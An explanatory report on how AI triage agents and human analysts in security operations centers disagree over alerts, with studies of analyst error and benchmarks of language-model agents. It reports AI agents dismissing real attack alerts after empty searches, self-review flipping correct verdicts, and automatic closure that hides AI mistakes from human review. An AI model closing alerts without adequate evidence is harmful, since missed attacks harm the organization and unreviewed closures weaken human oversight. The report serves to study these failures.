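# Resolving disagreements between AI triage tools and human security analysts

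## How alerts are triaged and where the AI and the analyst can disagree

A security operations center (SOC) is the team that watches an organization's systems for attacks and responds to them. Detection tools send the team an alert when activity matches a suspicious pattern. Triage is the first decision on each alert, whether to close it or investigate further. Analysts used to do all the triage themselves, but many SOCs now hand part of it to AI tools, including agents built on language models that gather evidence and return a verdict of malicious, benign or uncertain. In a survey of 444 security staff, the training organization SANS (2026) found that 79% of SOCs use AI or machine learning tools, though only 36% have built them into a defined workflow.

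The AI and the analyst often reach different verdicts on the same alert, and someone has to decide which one should stand. That decision depends a lot on what they disagree about and on whether the SOC's setup lets anyone notice the disagreement.

### From detection rule to closed ticket

An alert begins with a detection rule. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) describes a rule as a standing query, a pattern that software checks against every record in a stream of logged events, such as programs starting, people logging on or files changing. When a record matches, an alert goes into the analysts' queue.

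*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one such alert from a university SOC where two of the researchers worked as analysts. In July 2026, a campus machine connected to an address made of four common words joined by hyphens, the default pattern for a tunnel run by the internet company Cloudflare. These tunnels let outsiders reach a computer inside a private network. Students set them up for ordinary reasons, and at least one hacking group uses them to send commands to infected machines. The alert included a warning about that group and a request that the SOC confirm the traffic was legitimate.

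The alert becomes a ticket, where an analyst gathers evidence and records a decision. For a ticket like this one, the analyst first checks the outside address against reputation services, which list known malicious addresses. The analyst then searches the organization's logs in a security information and event management (SIEM) system to find which internal machine made the connection. Network records link that machine's temporary address to a device, and a registration database links the device to a person. Each lookup depends on the one before. Banstola and colleagues found that analysts spend most of this time copying values between browser tabs and only a small fraction of it making the judgment.

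If the activity looks harmless, the analyst closes the ticket and gives a reason. Microsoft's log search system, Sentinel, requires one of five: true positive, "benign positive" (suspicious but expected), false positive from bad rule logic, false positive from bad data, or undetermined. If the activity looks serious or too complex, the analyst escalates it. The survey *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes the usual tiers: tier 1 analysts, often junior, triage alerts, tier 2 investigates in depth, and tier 3 handles major incidents and proactively searches for attackers. If an attack is under way, the SOC can contain it, for example by isolating a computer or disabling an account.

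*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, describes an attack on a server at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. The attacker got in through a misconfigured database at 3:42 one morning in November 2021, downloaded three files two minutes later, and then used the server to scan other machines and guess passwords, which set off alerts. Analysts confirmed that the download was malicious and contained the attack by blocking traffic to and from the server. The attack produced 1,101 of the 17,839 alerts in that day's queue.

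### Why a rule can be right and the activity harmless

The Cloudflare rule matched the traffic its author intended. But many students run their own devices on a university network, and it is normal for a student to set up a tunnel there.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran give another example, written in a public rule format called Sigma. The rule fires when someone runs certutil, a Windows program, with an option that encodes a file as text. Attackers can use this to smuggle data out, but people also use it legitimately, and the rule's notes say that legitimate use will trigger it too. A better rule often can't fix the problem, because the log record may contain nothing that separates the two cases. They differ in who ran the command and why, and that information is stored in another system or known only to particular people.

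Yang and colleagues use the term "benign trigger" for an alert where the rule matched correctly and the organization has a legitimate explanation. They sorted 14.4 million alerts from December 2020 to July 2022 and put 49% in this category. Outside security firms that the SOC had hired to test its defenses caused 2.7 million of them, mostly while probing for a single well-known flaw. Others came from the SOC's own scheduled scans, or from old systems with weak encryption that the SOC tolerated. Another 27% of the alerts were failed attack attempts, and 24% had no clear explanation.

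Only 1,114 alerts, about 0.01%, belonged to successful attacks, and 1,101 of those came from the database break-in. The data cover only network alerts from one research center with an unusually open network. Other SOCs will have a different mix, but it would have to be very different for real attacks not to be rare.

### What a low base rate does to a good detector

The base rate is the share of alerts that are real attacks. Recall is the share of real attacks that receive a malicious verdict. Precision is the share of malicious verdicts that are correct. Recall and precision are easy to confuse, but a tool can do very well on one and very badly on the other.

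Suppose 10,000 alerts arrive and 10 of them are real attacks, a base rate of 0.1%. A triage tool catches 9 of the 10, so its recall is 90%. It also correctly classifies 99% of the 9,990 harmless alerts, but the other 1% produces about 100 false alarms. The analysts therefore receive about 109 alerts marked malicious, of which 9 are real attacks, so precision is about 8%.

In general, write *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the false positive rate, meaning the share of harmless alerts that the tool judges malicious. Then:

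precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

When *b* is tiny, false alarms far outnumber real attacks unless *f* is tiny too. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) credits Axelsson with formalizing this problem and still counts it as a main driver of alert fatigue, the loss of attention and care that too many alerts cause.

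The same tool's precision changes greatly with the mix of alerts. At the supercomputing center's base rate of 0.01%, it would fall below 1%. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on 1,247 alerts, of which 225 (18%) are attack-related. On those alerts, the tool's precision would be about 95%. A precision figure from a test set is a poor guide to precision on a live queue until someone adjusts it for the queue's base rate.

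The tool's benign verdicts, by contrast, look better than they are. In the example, the tool judges 9,891 alerts benign and only one of them is an attack, so 99.99% of its benign verdicts are right. But a tool that called everything benign would be right on 99.9% of all alerts and catch no attacks. Because attacks are so rare, an AI and an analyst can also agree on nearly every alert and still disagree about every attack. In *State of AI in the SOC 2026*, a survey by Prophet Security, which sells AI triage, 30% of AI users put the AI's agreement with experienced analysts at 90% or more. When few alerts are attacks, a SOC can learn almost nothing about missed attacks from that figure.

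### Three ways to divide the work

In the most cautious arrangement, the AI drafts a report and the analyst makes the decision. The university SOC's AI tool, the Companion, could search logs and look up addresses but could not change anything or close a ticket. Its reports contained evidence, a verdict and a recommended action. The analyst used, edited or discarded the report and took responsibility for the result.

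A second arrangement is automatic closure, in which the AI closes the alerts it classifies as benign and analysts see the rest. Microsoft's alert triage agent works this way for the alert types it supports.

In the third, the AI also acts to contain attacks. Microsoft's automatic attack disruption isolates devices and disables accounts while an attack is in progress, and analysts can undo its actions afterwards. Microsoft gives a confidence level of 99% or higher for containment, by which it means precision. To reach that level in the 10,000-alert example with the same recall, the tool could misjudge only about one harmless alert in 110,000, instead of the current one in 100. Microsoft's system combines many signals into a single incident before it acts, which should help, since a cluster of related warning signs is much more likely to be an attack than a lone alert is. But precision does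 not measure how many attacks the system did not act on.

Most SOCs seem to be on the cautious side. In Prophet Security's survey, 57% of respondents require a person to review every verdict before closure. For actions, 44% let the AI recommend and have a person execute, 30% let it carry out low-risk actions alone, 13% extend that to medium-risk actions, and 13% limit the AI to read-only triage. In *Chapter 3*, a survey report from Darktrace, another security vendor, only 14% allow AI to take remediation actions with no human in the loop. The two surveys probably differ on what counts as an action, and both companies have products to sell, so the exact percentages are somewhat suspect.

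### What the two sides disagree about

An AI and an analyst can disagree about the evidence, meaning what happened and on which machine. They can also agree on the evidence but reach different verdicts, or agree on the verdict but recommend different actions. Banstola and colleagues compared the Companion's drafts with the reports that six analysts filed on 108 tickets, and found that agreement on one of these doesn't guarantee agreement on the others. Analysts reused at least part of the draft's text on 91% of tickets, but kept its verdict on 67% and its recommended action on 69%.

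Disagreements about evidence are usually the easiest to settle, because someone can check it. In one ticket, a Windows machine had contacted a harmless service that reports a computer's public IP address. Some data-stealing malware also uses such services, so the alert linked to a malware sample as background. The Companion's draft named the malware and treated the sample as if it had been found on the machine, though nothing in the records connected the two.

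Re-examining an alert doesn't resolve a disagreement when both sides already have the same facts. In four tickets, the firewall had blocked incoming traffic that matched an attack signature but came from big cloud providers' addresses with clean reputations. The Companion labeled the traffic malicious, while the analysts closed the tickets as benign because nothing had got through. It's hard to call either side wrong, because the Companion was in effect judging whether the traffic was an attack and the analysts were judging whether it did any harm. The choice between these questions greatly affects scoring, since the base rate in the supercomputing center's figures is about 27% if failed attempts count as real attacks and 0.01% if they don't. A SOC needs to decide whether failed attempts count before it decides who made the mistake.

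Analysts and the AI can agree on the verdict but disagree about what to do. Analysts deleted the recommended action on 34 tickets. On two of those, they agreed that the activity was malicious and deleted the recommendation only because the account was already disabled or the firewall had already dropped the traffic.

Then there is direction. Whichever way the two sides split, the risk of a missed attack comes from siding with the one who said benign, and direction determines whether that is the analyst or the AI. The counts that Banstola and colleagues report work out like this:

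| AI's draft verdict | Analyst closed as benign | Analyst closed as uncertain | Analyst closed as malicious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 0 | 0 | 38 |
| Uncertain | 26 | 12 | 2 | 40 |
| Malicious | 7 | 1 | 22 | 30 |

The AI and the analyst reached different verdicts on 36 tickets. The analyst was less suspicious on 34 and more suspicious on 2. Local knowledge explains many of the 34, including 15 Cloudflare tunnel alerts that the AI left as uncertain and the analyst, who knew the campus, closed as benign.

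The top row stands out because analysts accepted all 38 benign drafts. The AI may have been right every time, which is plausible when most alerts are harmless, or analysts may have tended to agree because they had just read a neat argument for "benign". The study design can't distinguish between these explanations, because the analysts saw the AI's reasoning before they decided and nobody reworked the tickets independently. The analysts also chose which tickets to give the Companion, so the 108 tickets are not a random sample of the queue.

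### Disagreements that nobody sees

Those 38 tickets are the ones automatic closure would take away from the analysts. If the university SOC had used it and everyone had otherwise behaved the same, analysts would have seen 70 tickets and agreed with the AI on 34 of them. The measured agreement rate would have dropped from 67% to 49% with no change in the AI. In nearly every recorded correction, the analyst would have judged the ticket less suspicious than the AI did.

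An analyst can correct the AI for wrongly closing an alert only after looking at that alert. When alerts are closed automatically, no analyst has looked at them, and Tsegai and colleagues point out that they may get no further review. Without a review, there is no analyst verdict to compare with the AI's, and the lack of recorded disagreement in the SOC's statistics is easy to mistake for agreement.

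Wrongful containment tends to come to light because somebody can't log in and complains. A wrongly closed alert locks nobody out, so it prompts no such complaint. In the 10,000-alert example, the missed attack is among 9,891 closed alerts, and an analyst who checked 100 of them at random would have about a 1% chance of finding it. The SOC might well learn of the attack from outside the alert queue instead. The supercomputing center learned of four successful attacks that way after its network alerts missed them. Account owners reported two, and other people or tools found the rest.

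## Why analysts miss attacks and dismiss true alerts

Comparing an AI's verdict with an analyst's is a reliable check only if the analyst is right. In two studies that gave working analysts alerts with known answers, roughly one answer in six was wrong or missing, and the analysts did worse on the alerts that deserved attention than on the harmless ones. An analyst's verdict can also mean something other than what it seems to.

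### What analysts mean by a false positive

Analysts often say that nearly all their alerts are false. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) examined what analysts mean by this. They surveyed 20 SOC practitioners, then interviewed 21 people from seven SOCs, five of them British, for about an hour each. Of the 20 surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives. One lead analyst put the share of false positives at 99%.

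Most of that 99% were benign triggers, not mistakes by the tools. One SOC's rules kept correctly flagging computers with outdated, vulnerable versions of Java, but many companies knowingly run old Java and didn't want the alerts. Other alerts came from bad rules. One customer sold a piece of furniture called a "drop table", which is also a database command that attackers use to delete data, so every sale set off an alert. The SOC couldn't turn the rule off because it also catches real attacks.

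An analyst who writes "false positive" on a ticket may mean that the rule misfired, that the activity was legitimate, or that the organization has decided to tolerate the problem. An AI that reports the vulnerable Java as a real weakness is correct, but it will be marked wrong if it is scored against the ticket.

An analyst's verdict also depends on the consequences they would face for a mistake. Interviewees at SOCs that monitor other companies described analysts who reported a lot to customers because they were afraid of leaving something out. Pressure to close tickets has the opposite effect, and some SOCs judge analysts by how many they close. SANS has found for ten years running that the metric SOCs report most is the number of incidents handled, which doesn't measure whether the decisions were right.

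The interviews are now partly out of date. Only two of the 20 survey respondents used tools based on machine learning, and the agents that now investigate alerts did not exist then. But the label is still ambiguous, including in old tickets.

### How often analysts are wrong, and how often they disagree

In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 analysts at one European SOC the same six cases from that SOC's past alerts. The analysts had 30 minutes, their usual tools and no AI. They had to call each case a true or false alarm and explain why. They got 60 of the 72 decisions (83%) right.

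In one case, a computer inside the network tried to contact a server that attackers use to control infected machines, and the SOC's defenses blocked the connection. Three of the 12 analysts called it a false alarm. One of the study's lowest scorers justified a verdict by writing "action was prevented, it is OK", which returns to the earlier question of whether failed attempts count. That reasoning is risky in this case because a computer that tries to contact such a server is probably already infected.

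The individual answers also show how often two analysts would disagree. Of the 363 possible pairs of analysts who answered the same case, 82 (23%) gave opposite verdicts. The rate was 41% for the blocked connection, while everyone agreed about a scheduled security scan. Six cases from one SOC can't give a general rate, but any figure for disagreement between an AI and an analyst needs to be compared with the rate between analysts. At the university SOC, the AI and the analysts differed on 33% of tickets, but nobody knows how often two of those analysts would have differed from each other.

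Analysts were also often right without being able to say why. Only 22 of the 60 correct verdicts came with a valid explanation. For one alert about software developers' traffic, 11 analysts gave the right verdict, but only one could explain it. Some analysts probably understood more than they wrote down in the five minutes they had for each case. Still, an analyst who only feels that an alert is normal has little to offer when an AI disagrees and presents evidence.

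Even the answers used to score the analysts are somewhat uncertain. Moosmann and colleagues scored a case about Windows connection checks as a false alarm, but in a footnote they describe it as a true alert, because the machine involved should never have sent that traffic. If the footnote is correct, the analysts' score drops from 83% to 75%.

In *'Give Me Structure'* (2023), Kersten, Mulders and colleagues tested ten junior analysts at a commercial SOC in the Netherlands. They mixed real alerts with alerts from replayed attacks, and a senior analyst decided which ones were worth escalating. Five juniors worked as usual, and the other five followed a checklist covering the alert's history, related alerts, the target machine's behavior and any sign that an attack had succeeded.

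| | Right on alerts worth escalating | Right on other alerts | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working as usual | 29 of 44 (66%) | 53 of 56 (95%) | 82% |
| With the checklist | 39 of 44 (89%) | 53 of 56 (95%) | 92% |

The analysts who worked as usual were 82% accurate overall, but they dismissed a third of the alerts that mattered. Their individual scores on those alerts ranged from 3 out of 8 to 8 out of 9, though with so few judgments the differences between analysts were not statistically significant.

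The checklist group caught more without raising more false alarms, which suggests that many of the misses came from stopping too early. One analyst dismissed an alert about a control server because the two machines had exchanged only ten packets, below a cutoff of 50 that came from password-guessing alerts. The comparison isn't perfect, since Kersten and colleagues put the first five recruits in the checklist group and the next five in the other instead of assigning them at random. They also treated one senior analyst's opinion as the correct answer.

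### Too many alerts

A competent analyst might miss an attack for at least three reasons: too many alerts, a habit of ignoring alarms that are usually false, and a lack of practice with attacks because they are so rare. It helps to keep these separate because hiring more people would ease the first, but an analyst who has learned to ignore a rule's alerts will still ignore them when there are few other alerts to review.

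The workload figures come mostly from companies that sell products meant to reduce that workload. The Ponemon Institute surveyed 649 IT and security staff in North America for Crogl, which sells AI for security operations, and CIO Dive reports the averages. The figures from Vectra AI, a threat detection company, come from TechIntelPro's *Vectra AI 2026 Report Reveals Persistent Gap* (2026), which is close to a press release. Prophet Security ran its own survey, and Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026) gives the share of alerts that nobody investigated.

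| Company behind the 2026 survey | Respondents | Alerts per day | Not investigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crogl | 649 | 4,330 (average) | 63% |
| Vectra AI | 1,450 | 2,992 (average) | 63% |
| Prophet Security | 250 | about 100 (median), close to 1,000 (mean) | 28% |

These numbers don't fit together very well. According to TechSpective, the average organization in the Crogl survey has seven people to handle its alerts. If they investigate 37% of 4,330 alerts a day, each person investigates about 230, or one every two minutes in an eight-hour shift, but Prophet Security's respondents put the average investigation at 75 minutes. The respondents must mean different things by "alert" or "investigate", and a few very large organizations pull the averages up.

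SANS has a less direct interest in the answer, though its surveys also have sponsors. A March 2026 SANS Institute paper, sponsored by TandemTrace, cites SANS's 2025 survey for the claim that nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated. The exact share is unknown, but many SOCs probably leave a large part of their alerts unopened. In Prophet Security's survey, 60% of respondents said that an alert nobody investigated had later become a serious incident, though an analyst who opened the alert might not have recognized the attack.

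Overload also affects the alerts that analysts do open. Ndichu and colleagues describe analysts coping by suppressing whole classes of alerts, skimming the queue by severity and relying too heavily on the severity scores their tools assign. An attacker whose activity gets a low score can then go unnoticed. They define alert fatigue to include a drop in accuracy over a shift, too many false positives and too many uninvestigated alerts.

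Experimental evidence for that drop is limited. The Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* describes a test in which 148 participants investigated two cases. Completeness fell by 29% from the first case to the second when they worked manually, and by 16% when they used a tool from the vendor Dropzone AI. But the first case involved Amazon cloud storage and the second a Microsoft login service, so the second may simply have been harder. Two cases are also much less work than a full shift.

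### Alarms that people learn to ignore

Kersten and colleagues observed this habit with an alert that warned of possible Dridex malware. The alert was based on a "JA3 hash", a fingerprint of how a program sets up an encrypted connection. Two analysts had seen many false alarms from JA3 rules and wrongly dismissed this one. An analyst in the checklist group had the same prior belief, remarking that "JA3 is never interesting for us", but went on to judge the alert worth escalating.

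Analysts can reasonably consider a rule's record. If a rule has been wrong 200 times, its next alert is probably a false alarm, and the checklist tells analysts to look at the alert's history. But it is a mistake to dismiss an alert on that history alone. The record may also be weaker evidence than it looks, because it consists of earlier analysts' verdicts, and perhaps nobody checked those either.

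Laboratory studies outside security find a similar pattern. Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, summarize experiments in which people who were told that an alarm system was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time responded to roughly that share of its alarms. This is a bad strategy if missing a real alarm would do serious harm, because someone who responds to a quarter of the alarms, with no way to tell real alarms from false ones, will miss about three quarters of the real ones.

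Layman and Roden's own experiment used a security task, and they analyzed results from 51 participants recruited at a university. Each participant judged 50 alerts about accounts that had logged in from two distant cities within a short time. Half the alerts were false for one group, and 86% were false for the other. The second group took about 21 seconds per alert, compared with 16 for the first, and its median precision was 0.33, compared with 0.80.

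Most of that drop in precision comes from the second group's mix of alerts rather than from worse judgment. With the first group's recall and false positive rate, precision on that mix would still fall to about 0.39. On average, the first group got 75% of its decisions right and the second 76%. Recall didn't fall significantly, with medians of 0.83 and 0.86.

So these participants did not learn to ignore the alarms. One reported escalating many doubtful alerts to avoid missing a threat, which had no penalty in the lab. But the participants were not told how reliable the system was or whether their answers were right, and they finished in under an hour. An analyst who has closed hundreds of alerts from the same rule has had far more opportunity to stop trusting it.

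### Attacks too rare to recognize

An analyst can also take an alert seriously, look at the evidence and still not recognize the attack, because attacks are rare and the analyst has seen very few. In a 2012 experiment by Dutt and colleagues, summarized by Layman and Roden, one group trained on a set of alerts in which 52% were real threats, and another on a set in which 12% were. Both groups then judged a set in which 32% were real. The group that had trained on more threats caught more of the threats in this set and raised fewer false alarms.

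After the training, people caught more threats and raised fewer false alarms. If the training had only made them more willing to call things malicious, false alarms would have gone up too. It therefore made them better at telling threats from harmless activity, whereas a normal alert queue has the opposite effect.

Sawyer and Hancock found in 2018 that people get worse at spotting malicious emails as those emails become rarer. According to Layman and Roden, the effect appeared only when 99% of the emails were harmless, which could be why they didn't find it in their own experiment, where the figure was 86%.

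Attacks are rarer in real alert queues than in any of these experiments. At the supercomputing center, alerts from successful attacks were about 100 times rarer than the malicious emails in that study. But nearly all of those alerts came from the one database break-in, so the analysts had many chances to notice it. Analysts don't get that many chances when an attack produces only one or two alerts.

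### The Target breach

The best-known case of a SOC failing to act on a true alert is the 2013 theft of customers' credit card data from the American retailer Target, which Alahmadi and colleagues retell from an earlier account. A few months before the breach, Target had installed a $1.6 million malware detection system from the security company FireEye. The system detected the attackers' malware and raised a high-risk alert. Target's SOC in Bangalore escalated the alert to the SOC in Minneapolis, which took no action.

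Detection and the first escalation worked. The failure came when the people who received the escalation had to decide what to do. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the Minneapolis team may have been skeptical of the alert and given it low priority. That would fit the pattern of people learning to ignore alarms, but it is a guess about the team's thinking, and an overloaded team could have done the same.

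The system could also have deleted the malicious file by itself, but Target's security staff had switched that feature off, which left the response to the alert entirely up to people. Alahmadi and colleagues say this was not unusual. Most SOCs had seen so many false alarms that they didn't trust a tool to take actions that might disrupt the business.

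## How AI tools reach wrong verdicts and what evidence they should need to close an alert

An AI triage tool can dismiss a real attack even though it doesn't get tired of false alarms. In one notable mistake from recent tests, the AI searches the logs for signs of an attack, finds nothing, and closes the alert as if it had shown that the activity was harmless.

### How often AI agents dismiss attacks

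Tsegai and colleagues built a test, ALERT-BENCH, to study these mistakes. They replayed recorded activity from a four-day attack scenario through a working SIEM system, whose rules raised 1,247 alerts, 225 of them attack-related. The AI receives one alert at a time, decides what to search for in the logs, and then either dismisses or escalates the alert.

They ran the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, in five different ways. The number of attack alerts that each method dismissed works out as follows:

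| Method | How the AI works | Attack alerts dismissed (of 225) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches, then answers | 91 (40%) |
| ReAct | Makes up to five searches, choosing each one in light of the last result | 116 (52%) |
| Self-Consistency | Runs three separate ReAct investigations and takes the majority verdict | 122 (54%) |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticizes and revises its own verdict | 115 (51%) |
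| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then writes and answers questions that check its verdict | 158 (70%) |

The best method, which was also the simplest, still dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts. Chain-of-Verification processed more than six times as much text per alert and did much worse.

The logs usually held enough evidence to raise suspicion. Between them, the five methods escalated 199 of the 225 attack alerts, while the best single method escalated 134. All five used the same model and search tools, so whether the AI missed an attack depended a lot on how it investigated.

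### When a search finds nothing

The problem is clearest with ReAct, which dismissed 30% of attack alerts when at least one of its searches returned a record and 99% when none did. Four of the five methods dismissed at least 88% of attack alerts when their searches returned no records, and the fifth dismissed 80%.

This could be reasonable if attacks nearly always left something for the AI to find. How much an empty search should reassure anyone depends on how often attacks and harmless activity each produce one:

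odds of an attack after an empty search = odds before × P(empty search, if an attack) / P(empty search, if harmless)

If a search is one-tenth as likely to come up empty for an attack as for harmless activity, an empty result cuts the odds of an attack by a factor of ten. An empty result that is equally likely in both cases doesn't change the odds.

Counts from Tsegai and colleagues give a rough estimate of this ratio. Across the five methods, 211 of 1,125 investigations of attack alerts (18.8%) and 937 of 5,110 investigations of harmless alerts (18.3%) ended in a dismissal with no records found. The ratio is almost exactly 1, so an empty search on these alerts was no evidence of safety. (The counts leave out the few cases that the AI escalated despite finding nothing.) Although 82% of these dismissals were correct, 82% of all the alerts were harmless, so dismissing alerts at random would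 have been right just as often.

A search can come up empty because the AI chose the wrong time period or search term, or because the log it needed doesn't exist. *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when some logs are missing. In one reconstructed break-in, the web server had created a suspicious file. With all the logs available, an agent searched the machine's own records and found the evidence. Without the network logs, the agent queried a web access log that was no longer there and never found the evidence, although the machine's records still contained it.

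According to *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026), finding nothing justifies a "no" only when the records completely cover everything the question asks about. Suppose someone asks whether any paper at a conference has a certain phrase in its title. A full index of the conference's titles can justify a "no", but the top 20 results of a keyword search or a full index of only the main track can't.

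If an alert depends on whether anyone signed in to an account from abroad this week, a complete sign-in log for the week can settle that question, but even a complete log of the office network alone can't.

Language models often miss this distinction. Min and colleagues gave models from three families matched questions that differed only in how much the records covered. When the wording only implied that the records were partial, the models often still answered "no". Changing the prompt mostly replaced this error with the opposite one, answering "unknown" when the records justified a "no". So telling an AI to be careful about missing evidence may just make it escalate more alerts of every kind.

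### Self-review and stopping too soon

Asking the AI to check its own work made its verdicts less accurate. Self-Refine corrected 16 wrong verdicts but changed 79 correct ones to wrong. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and changed 132 correct ones to wrong.

Self-Refine mostly changed dismissals to escalations, which raised its false alarms from 8 to 65. Chain-of-Verification instead changed many correct escalations to dismissals, which reduced the number of attack alerts it caught from 121 to 67.

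In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 verdict changes, the AI retrieved no new record and only reinterpreted evidence it already had. About 91% of its first verdicts were correct, so changing 95 of them at random would have made about 86 correct verdicts wrong and corrected 9 wrong ones. The AI's review did only slightly better.

The third failure is that none of the five methods consistently investigated more before dismissing an alert than before escalating one. More investigation makes sense before a dismissal because nobody may look at the alert again. The average number of searches before the two decisions differed by at most 25%, and four methods made fewer searches that returned records before dismissing an alert than before escalating one. ReAct, for example, averaged 0.92 such searches before a dismissal and 1.24 before an escalation.

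This failure partly overlaps with the first, since empty searches lead to dismissals. It also resembles the mistake of the junior analysts who missed attacks because they stopped too early. Those analysts did better with a checklist, but the AI had no equivalent.

### How AIDA investigates an alert

Tsegai and colleagues designed a system called AIDA to fix these three failures. It divides the work among three language-model agents and an ordinary program that runs the searches. They share a record of the investigation that none of them can overwrite.

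1. **Investigation.** The investigator decides what evidence it needs, and the program runs up to five searches. The program records whether each search found something, found nothing or failed to run.
2. **Commitment.** The investigator commits to a verdict and cites the records that support it. This gives the next agent a fixed claim to examine.
3. **Challenge.** The challenger sees the alert, the verdict and the records, but not the investigator's reasoning. It can object that the records contradict the verdict, or that specific evidence is missing.
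4. **Judgment.** The judge weighs the verdict and the challenge against the records. It either decides or orders another round of searches and names what to look for, up to a limit of three rounds.

The judge needs concrete evidence of malicious activity to escalate an alert. To close one, it needs evidence that explains the activity as harmless, or an alert whose own content shows no attack tools, scanning or other abnormal behavior. Under its instructions, a search that finds no related threats isn't enough to close an alert. For example, when an attacker scans a website, the alert may contain the name of the scanning tool while the logs contain nothing else of interest. The AI should then escalate based on the alert alone.

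One of the test alerts reported a successful login to a mail server. The investigator found seven logins to one account from one internal address within three minutes. It considered this too fast for a person, concluded that an attacker was using a script, and gave its verdict a confidence of 0.95. The challenger objected that there were no failed logins and no logins from outside the network, and that a mail program reconnecting would produce the same pattern. The judge agreed and correctly closed the alert.

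The evidence for closing the alert was weaker than it looks, though. A mail program reconnecting would explain seven logins without a failure, but nobody confirmed that this happened. An attacker using a stolen password from a hijacked computer inside the network could produce the same pattern.

### How well AIDA works

On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%). It sent 230 alerts (18.4%) to analysts, 12 of which were false alarms. It averaged 4.8 searches before closing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one, and it always found at least one record before reaching a verdict on an attack alert. Each alert took about 13 seconds and cost about 11 cents.

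The 18.4% figure mostly reflects the test's mix of alerts, since a perfect tool would have sent analysts 18.0% of them. If AIDA had the same error rates on 10,000 alerts containing 10 attacks, it would send analysts about 127 alerts. About 10 would be real, and the rest, more than nine in ten, would be false alarms.

The test is also easier than it looks. Two rules about web server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless alerts in the sample. Someone who knew this could beat AIDA by escalating every alert from those two rules and dismissing the rest, which would miss five attack alerts and raise no false alarms. AIDA didn't have this information, so its score still means something. But the test hardly measures whether an AI can tell an attack from harmless activity that sets off the same rule, which is most of triage. Only five of the attack alerts came from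 service scanning or an attempt to gain administrator rights, and AIDA missed four of them.

Tsegai and colleagues also tested AIDA on a second scenario from the same family of datasets, with 337 alerts and a wider range of attack activity. It caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and raised two false alarms. The alert it missed involved an attacker requesting many different web pages in quick succession. The investigator searched for only one of those page addresses and found just the original alert, and the challenger and judge accepted that result. Splitting the work among several agents doesn't help much if none of them detects that the search was too narrow.

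To find out which parts matter, the researchers removed agents one at a time and tested each version on 300 alerts, 54 of them attack-related. Their precision and recall figures correspond to these counts:

| Version | Attack alerts missed (of 54) | False alarms (of 246) | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator alone | 4 | 5 | 6,737 |
| Investigator and challenger, with the challenger deciding | 3 | 9 | 14,589 |
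| Investigator and judge | 2 | 4 | 15,383 |
| All three | 4 | 1 | 36,988 |

The investigator alone missed no more attacks than the full system. The challenger and judge seem to reduce false alarms instead. This fits the main test, where all 31 verdicts that the judge reversed were escalations of harmless alerts. The differences are small, and only the benefit of a separate judge was statistically significant, so the experiment can't show that the challenger contributes anything.

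AIDA's large advantage over the five earlier methods in catching attacks probably comes from how its investigator works. The investigator is instructed to treat dismissal as the riskier decision, try other searches when the first ones find little, and take attack signs in the alert seriously. The researchers didn't test those instructions separately from the rest of the design. If the instructions account for most of the improvement, a SOC could get most of it with about a fifth of the full system's processing.

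The choice of model matters too. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and is well behind current models. When Tsegai and colleagues ran AIDA with smaller open models, Qwen3.5 9B matched GPT-4.1, while Llama 3.1 8B missed 49 of 54 attack alerts. They haven't tested AIDA with analysts, so we don't know whether its record of the investigation would help an analyst catch its mistakes.

### Whether newer models do better

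Newer models do very well when given the right evidence. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) introduces SIABench, a benchmark that includes 135 triage alerts, each with a recording of the relevant network traffic. On a set of 100 alerts, half of them attacks, GPT-5 was right on 98 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 96. On the other 35 alerts, each model caught four of the five attacks, but five attacks are too few to tell us much about how often the models miss them.

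SIABench tests whether an AI can interpret evidence, while ALERT-BENCH also tests whether it can find that evidence. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that even recent models can be good at the first and much worse at the second, using tasks from fields such as customer service and healthcare. When Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol received a fixed case and had to allow, block or defer an action, they were right at least 94% of the time. When they had to investigate for themselves and then correctly refrain from acting, they succeeded only 59–66% of the time, and often failed because they stopped before completing the investigation. The two tasks used different cases, so the comparison isn't exact, but closing an alert is much more like the second task.

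The best models are getting better at finding evidence. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra gathered enough evidence to establish 80% of the attacker's actions when it had all the logs. The average for eleven models, including conditions with missing logs, was 44%. An AI doesn't need to reconstruct the whole attack to see that an alert is malicious, so these figures don't measure how many attacks the models would miss. The models' reports cited enough evidence to establish only 25% of the actions, so an analyst who relied on the report would see less than the AI had found.

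*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested Gemini 4 on triage in a simulated company modeled on Google's public descriptions of its systems. Gemini 4 cut false alarms from about 33 a day to 3, but it also closed 21 of the 59 alerts that contained signs of an attack. Some of those attacks had set off other alerts that stayed open, but 12 of the 39 attacks that the system had detected had no alert left in the analysts' queue. Gemini 4 hadn't made anything up, since every event it cited was in the records.

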